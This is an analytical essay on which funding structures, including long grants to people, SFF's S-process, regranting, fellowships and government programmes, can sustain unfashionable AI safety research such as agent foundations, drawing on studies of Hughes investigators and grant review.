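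## Which funding structures sustain unfashionable safety research?

Evidence from other sciences favours long grants to individual researchers, with a lenient first review and a stricter second one. Most of this evidence comes from American medical research, where governments and charities fund the work and venture investors play little part. Safety research that nobody can sell also depends on donors and governments, but its funders have mostly given shorter and smaller grants.

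### Tolerating early failure

A researcher who has to show results soon may be right to avoid an untested method, even if it would be expected to produce more good results in the long run. Suppose an established method has a 50% chance of producing a good result in any year. A new method has a 25% chance of working. If it works, it produces a good result every year. If it doesn't, the researcher finds out after a year and goes back to the established method.

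| Expected good results over five years | Established method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Funding lasts all five years | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Funding stops if the first year brings no result | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A new method is worth trying when a researcher's funding is secure, but a safer one is the better choice if the funder would stop paying after one bad year.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyzed this problem with a more general model. The best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for long-run success. The later reward keeps people from doing very little during the protected years. Manso also found that job security and timely feedback are essential. In the example, if the researcher needed three years to discover that the new method had failed, trying it first would produce only 2 good results on average, fewer than the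 established method.

Keeping the promise is the hard part for a funder. Stopping may look sensible after two bad years, and a researcher who expects the funder to stop will choose a safe project from the start. Staged financing gives venture investors this option to stop. It makes risky experiments affordable, as the earlier examples of financing risk showed, but it can also make the people running them more cautious.

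### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known test of these ideas, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), compares American biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large medical charity, with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder.

A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project with agreed deliverables. The Hughes institute appointed a person, usually for five years, and let that person change direction at any time. Investigators who lost their appointments had their funding phased out over two years. All investigators presented their work to each other every year, so they received plenty of criticism without risking their appointments each time.

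The first review was lenient in practice. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the end of the first term, and their achievements made no clear difference to who did. At the second review, 28% of those remaining lost theirs, and achievement mattered a good deal.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators and compared how each group's output changed.

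| | Effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | +55% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Papers that did worse than the scientist's worst earlier paper | +35% |

The investigators had more big successes and more flops, as you would expect from people taking more risks, though the estimate for flops doesn't adjust for each person's earlier output. Their topics also changed more after the appointment than the comparison group's did, with about 10% less overlap between old and new keywords.

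However, the institute did not assign these appointments at random. It looked for scientists who had just had a major success, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The additional flops are evidence against the idea that it simply picked stars, but not against this kind of selection. Hughes investigators also had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so some of the gain may be due to more money instead of better terms.

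A determined scientist can sometimes do exploratory research on a conventional grant. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize. If the evidence had come a year or two later, the funding would probably have ended.

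The study of the Hughes institute by Azoulay and colleagues is weaker evidence about safety research, because the institute chose people with a proven record in a field where colleagues could recognise a major success. A young theorist in agent foundations rarely has such a record. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily the programme could grow beyond its small elite.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

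Most grant-makers ask experts to score proposals, which may put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this at an American medical school that was inviting ideas for research on a hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers to each evaluate 15 of the 150 anonymized proposals, chosen at random.

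One study measured novelty by checking which of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. More novel proposals scored lower, by up to 2.7 points on a ten-point scale. The penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little novelty raised the score.

This part of the study was not a true experiment, because novelty can't be randomly assigned to proposals. The result also depends on statistical adjustments for the topic, the proposal's format and the applicant's record. Without them, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments are necessary, but can't rule out that the most novel ideas were less promising.

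Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal, so their other main finding is causal. Evaluators gave lower scores to work close to their own expertise, and the closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Specialists seem to notice more faults. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone, the average proposal moved about 32 places.

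The two effects may oppose each other for a small field such as agent foundations. Most members of a typical safety panel know little about it, which by itself should make them kinder to it than to proposals in their own areas, but they may also mark it down as strange. These results come from one medical school, and nobody has run a similar experiment on safety proposals.

### Short grants and regranting

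Short grants let theorists work without an employer. In 2023 the Lightspeed Grants programme recommended $9.6 million in grants, much of it for individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list (2023) includes $266,000 for James Payor's alignment research, $100,400 for Jha Agent Foundations Research and $32,500 for a project on agency. Few universities or companies would have hired people to do this work.

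The weakness of such grants is that they may not be renewed. Payor was on SFF's list again in 2025, but the Jha project was not. That doesn't show anyone rejected it, since the researcher may have finished it or found a job. But someone living on one-year grants has to start looking for the next one about halfway through each.

Regranting is faster and more personal. A donor gives several people a budget each, and they can fund whatever they like without asking a committee. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains one such grant, of $25,000, made through the funding platform Manifund. PIBBSS brings researchers from fields such as biology and philosophy into AI safety. The grantmaker, who helped to run a larger training programme called MATS, thought the main safety funders had moved toward applied research, leaving "blue sky" work neglected.

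The donor also admitted not knowing how to evaluate such research, and relied on the judgment of people at PIBBSS. This is a common problem with regranting. One person can back an idea that a committee would reject, but may be no better at recognising a good one. The donor gave the smallest amount PIBBSS would accept, partly to leave room for others, and thought the grant made little difference because PIBBSS already had a large budget.

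### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF uses a selection method that should suit unfashionable work. Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with an additional dollar. A program then lets the evaluators take turns, each giving money to the applicant they value most at that point. In the invented example below, three evaluators score four projects that each need $200,000, and there is $600,000 to spend.

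| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theory | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Monitoring tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Training course | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Policy research | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.7 |

If only one evaluator is excited about a new theory, a committee that funds the proposals with the highest average scores can reject it. If the evaluators instead take turns choosing projects, each funds a favourite. The theory then gets its money, but monitoring tools that everyone likes and no one ranks first can get nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund.

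The Survival and Flourishing Fund used three panels in 2025, and their recommendations for the same organisation could differ widely. The main panel of six recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, while the three-person panel on freedom recommended just over $1 million. For MIRI, the former centre of agent foundations research, the figures were $46,000 and $1.56 million.

But agent foundations may not have needed a champion. SFF also created an artificial evaluator that used the average of everyone's estimates. Its recommendations included nothing for MIRI or PIBBSS, but about 9.6% went to the seven recipients working on agent foundations, roughly twice their share from the main panel. This is evidence against the idea that averaging always hurts unusual research, though it covers only one year and the evaluators had discussed the applications with each other first.

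A full round takes six to eight months, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. To shorten the wait, SFF makes advance payments called speculation grants, usually within a month of approval. These can cover most of what a theorist gets. In 2025 John Wentworth received $200,000 of a $258,000 total in advance, and Payor's advance of $210,000 was slightly more than the panels later recommended.

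The Survival and Flourishing Fund is weak on continuity because it changes its evaluators from year to year. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three members of the main panel, none of whom was among the four publicly named in 2025. A theorist may therefore have to find a new supporter each time.

SFF also relies heavily on one funder, even though it has several evaluators. Jaan Tallinn was its only funder in 2025, and in 2023 he was the largest funder of both SFF and Lightspeed, which had separate evaluators. Tallinn can also give money outside the evaluation process. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round was complete, and the evaluators later recommended only $223,000 for it. This freedom may well help unusual projects, but it means a change in his interests can affect the whole programme.

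The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to bring in other donors. It offers matching pledges, in which Tallinn adds between 25 cents and $4 for each dollar an organisation raises elsewhere. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also recommended grants beyond those Tallinn was willing to fund. The fund made much more progress in attracting donors when Dustin Moskovitz contributed to the 2026 round.

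### Universities and fellowships

A permanent university post gives a researcher the best protection from changes in funders' tastes, as it did for the neural network researchers whom CIFAR brought together. Getting hired is difficult, because departments choose people who publish in recognised fields and can teach their courses. Agent foundations lies between mathematics, philosophy and computer science, so each department may think it belongs in another.

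Donors can make the university route easier for people at the start of their careers. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers the strongest applicants to its PhD fellowship up to $40,000 a year on top of their other funding (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). The foundation supports research on how several AI systems can cooperate, which has had less attention than the behaviour of single systems. A doctorate gives a student several years to work on one problem, though the student then has to find a job.

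Fellowships outside universities are much shorter. PIBBSS's first winter programme, in Cape Town, lasts about three months and ends in February 2027. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* describes full funding for people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. In PIBBSS's earlier summer programme, mentors made the final choices, so an applicant could be accepted without sharing the staff's taste in research.

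One success is Adam Shai's work applying computational mechanics to language models. Computational mechanics is a theory of how systems store information about their past to predict their future. PIBBSS helped develop Shai's idea, although it was already fairly mature when PIBBSS took it up. Lightspeed Grants recommended $75,500 for his research in 2023.

The donor in *Why I funded PIBBSS* thought that people who connect new theory with experiments need 12 to 24 months to develop. A three-month programme can introduce them to a problem, but somebody else has to fund the work that follows.

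### Government programmes and focused research organisations

Governments can pay for longer and larger projects than most donors. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives programme directors a budget and wide freedom to choose projects, much as DARPA does in the United States. Its Safeguarded AI programme started with £59 million to work towards AI systems that come with a mathematical proof that their actions stay within agreed limits. Few companies would have paid for this, since nobody knew whether it could work outside simple settings.

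Such a programme mainly protects work that fits its director's vision. A new director or government can also change the priorities, as happened at DARPA in the 1970s. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to reflect a stronger focus on crime and national security. That summer, the institute still launched the Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million and welcomed theoretical work.

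A focused research organisation is a nonprofit that scientists set up to solve one problem and then close. It typically has ten to thirty people, a budget of tens of millions of dollars and about five years to finish the work. One such organisation develops Lean, a language in which mathematicians and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check.

This structure suits work that is too large for a university group and has no market, but whose goal is clear in advance. Its founders need a plan with milestones to raise the money. That makes it a poor fit for exploratory theory, where finding the right question may take most of the time.

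### A theory group that needs seven years

Suppose three theorists need $600,000 a year for seven years, or $4.2 million in total. They expect no major result before year five and can't say what it will be. The table shows how they would probably fare under each funding structure.

| Structure | First application | After two years without results | When the main donor's wealth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
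| One-year project grants | May fund one or two of the three | Renewal is unlikely | Renewal is even less likely |
| Long grant to people | Hard to win without a strong record | Funding continues | Safe if the donor has already paid |
| University posts | Perhaps one theorist gets a post | The salary continues | The salary continues, but donors may stop paying for the others |
| SFF | One keen evaluator may secure about a year | A new panel decides | The whole round may shrink |
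| Regranting | Quick, but too small | Depends on one person's loyalty | The regrantor's budget shrinks |
| Government programme | Must fit the programme's aims | Depends on agreed milestones | No direct effect |
| Fellowship | Takes individuals for a few months | Already over | Fewer places next year |
| Focused research organisation | Unlikely without a defined goal | The board may change the plan | Safe if the donors have already paid |

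Several of these structures are too small. A regrant of $25,000 would pay for about two weeks of the group's work. A grant of £1 million from the Alignment Project would last around two years. In SFF's 2025 round, the Eisenstat Research Program was due $593,000, almost exactly what this group would need for one year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) might sustain unfashionable safety research because one excited evaluator can be enough to get a group funded. If each of twelve evaluators has an independent 10% chance of being excited enough to fund a group, there is a 72% chance that at least one will be. With the same odds, a committee that needed seven of twelve votes would approve the group about once in 20,000 tries.

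Keeping that support for seven years is much harder. If SFF chose twelve new evaluators every year, the group's chance of finding a supporter every time would be 0.72⁷, or about 10%. With grants that lasted two or three years, the group would need only three approvals, and its chance would rise to 37%. Bringing back evaluators who had supported the group would also improve its chance. But even a funder that is very good at finding unusual projects may stop funding most of them if they need new approval each year.

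Under any system of short grants, a group would be most at risk of losing its funding if it had no results after two years. The Hughes comparison suggests that two years is too early to judge. The investigators did no better than the comparison group for the first three years after their appointments, and a clear gap appeared only after four or five.

On Hughes terms, the group would have a five-year appointment and, even if it then failed its review, two more years of funding while the programme phased it out. If it instead faced yearly reviews with the same pass rate as the first Hughes review, about 85%, it would have only a 36% chance of passing the six renewals needed to stay funded for seven years.

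If the main donor's wealth halves, how much a group loses depends on whether it already has the money. Suppose the donor gives away $20 million a year, of which $12 million is already promised. If the budget falls to $10 million, the donor can't pay those promised grants in full. If the donor cuts them all equally, a group promised $600,000 gets $500,000. A group waiting for renewal gets nothing, while one that was paid in full at the start keeps its whole grant.

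If the group can earn 4% a year on unspent money, a donor could fund all seven years in advance with about $3.7 million today, which is less than the sum of the yearly payments. The donor would give up the right to stop funding the work, as investors do when they pay for a neolab's research in one large round. For the group, money in the bank is safer than a promise of future payments, though the FTX collapse showed that even money already received can be at risk.

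Several donors are safer than one, provided they don't all lose money at the same time. If three donors each gave $200,000 a year and one stopped, the group would still have $400,000, enough to pay two of its members. But much of the wealth behind safety research comes from technology shares, so a crash could hit all three donors at once. Matching pledges link donors even more closely, because with a dollar-for-dollar pledge the group loses $2 for each dollar that outside donors hold back.

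### Does protection also help bad research survive?

A funder that commits money for seven years will sometimes pay for five years of work that everyone can see is failing. This is a serious objection to long funding commitments, especially in a field with no customers and few experiments. A group protected from its funders may also stop listening to anyone who disagrees with it.

Whether an early review saves money depends on how well reviewers can tell good groups from bad ones. Suppose a donor funds ten groups like the one above, two of which would produce something important if funded for all seven years. The table compares full funding with a review after two years.

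| Policy | Good groups that pass | Bad groups that pass | Total cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | $42.0m | 2.0 | $21.0m |
| Review no better than a coin toss | 50% | 50% | $27.0m | 1.0 | $27.0m |
| Slightly informative review | 60% | 40% | $25.2m | 1.2 | $21.0m |
| Accurate review | 80% | 20% | $21.6m | 1.6 | $13.5m |

An accurate review is clearly worthwhile. With a slightly informative one, the donor pays as much per success as with no review and gets 40% fewer successes. That loss matters more in a field with very few capable people, because the donor can't simply spend the savings on equally good groups.

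Early reviews of unusual research are probably closer to random than to accurate. Boudreau and colleagues cite several studies in which experts barely agreed about the same proposals. But they also found signs that specialists drew more meaningful distinctions than larger, less expert groups, especially among the best proposals. A funder could improve an early review by asking the few people who understand the work, though in a small field they are likely to be the applicants' friends or rivals.

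The Hughes programme also reviewed its investigators, but it delayed the demanding review until they had work to judge. More than a quarter of those who reached that review lost their appointments. Hughes investigators produced more failures and more of the most-cited papers, and the increase in most-cited papers was larger in percentage terms. This evidence supports giving researchers long first terms, but not funding them unconditionally.

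Researchers can also correct themselves without a funder threatening to stop paying. In a reply to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a former leader of PIBBSS said they had been dissatisfied with its research after the first two years. Many theories had seemed compelling but led to nothing concrete, because nobody had found a way to test them. PIBBSS began looking for projects that could make testable predictions about real systems, and brought in more people who experiment on AI models.

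The donor had feared that PIBBSS would change in this way, drifting toward mainstream interpretability and leaving unusual ideas without support. Another reader doubted that scientists such as Darwin or Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had depended on quick feedback from existing systems. PIBBSS's research director replied that Shannon had surely benefited from the practical technology of his time. The former leader proposed that experimental work make up 10–15% of the fellowship, with anything above 20% a cause for concern.

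Tests can help theorists discover mistakes early, which is desirable in Manso's model, but only if the tests measure what the theory is about. A failed prediction about today's language models is useful for judging a theory of those models, but may reveal little about a theory of much more capable systems that don't exist yet. To judge the second kind of theory, a funder has to rely more on mathematical progress and on criticism from other specialists, and should expect to back more bad theories and reject more good ones.
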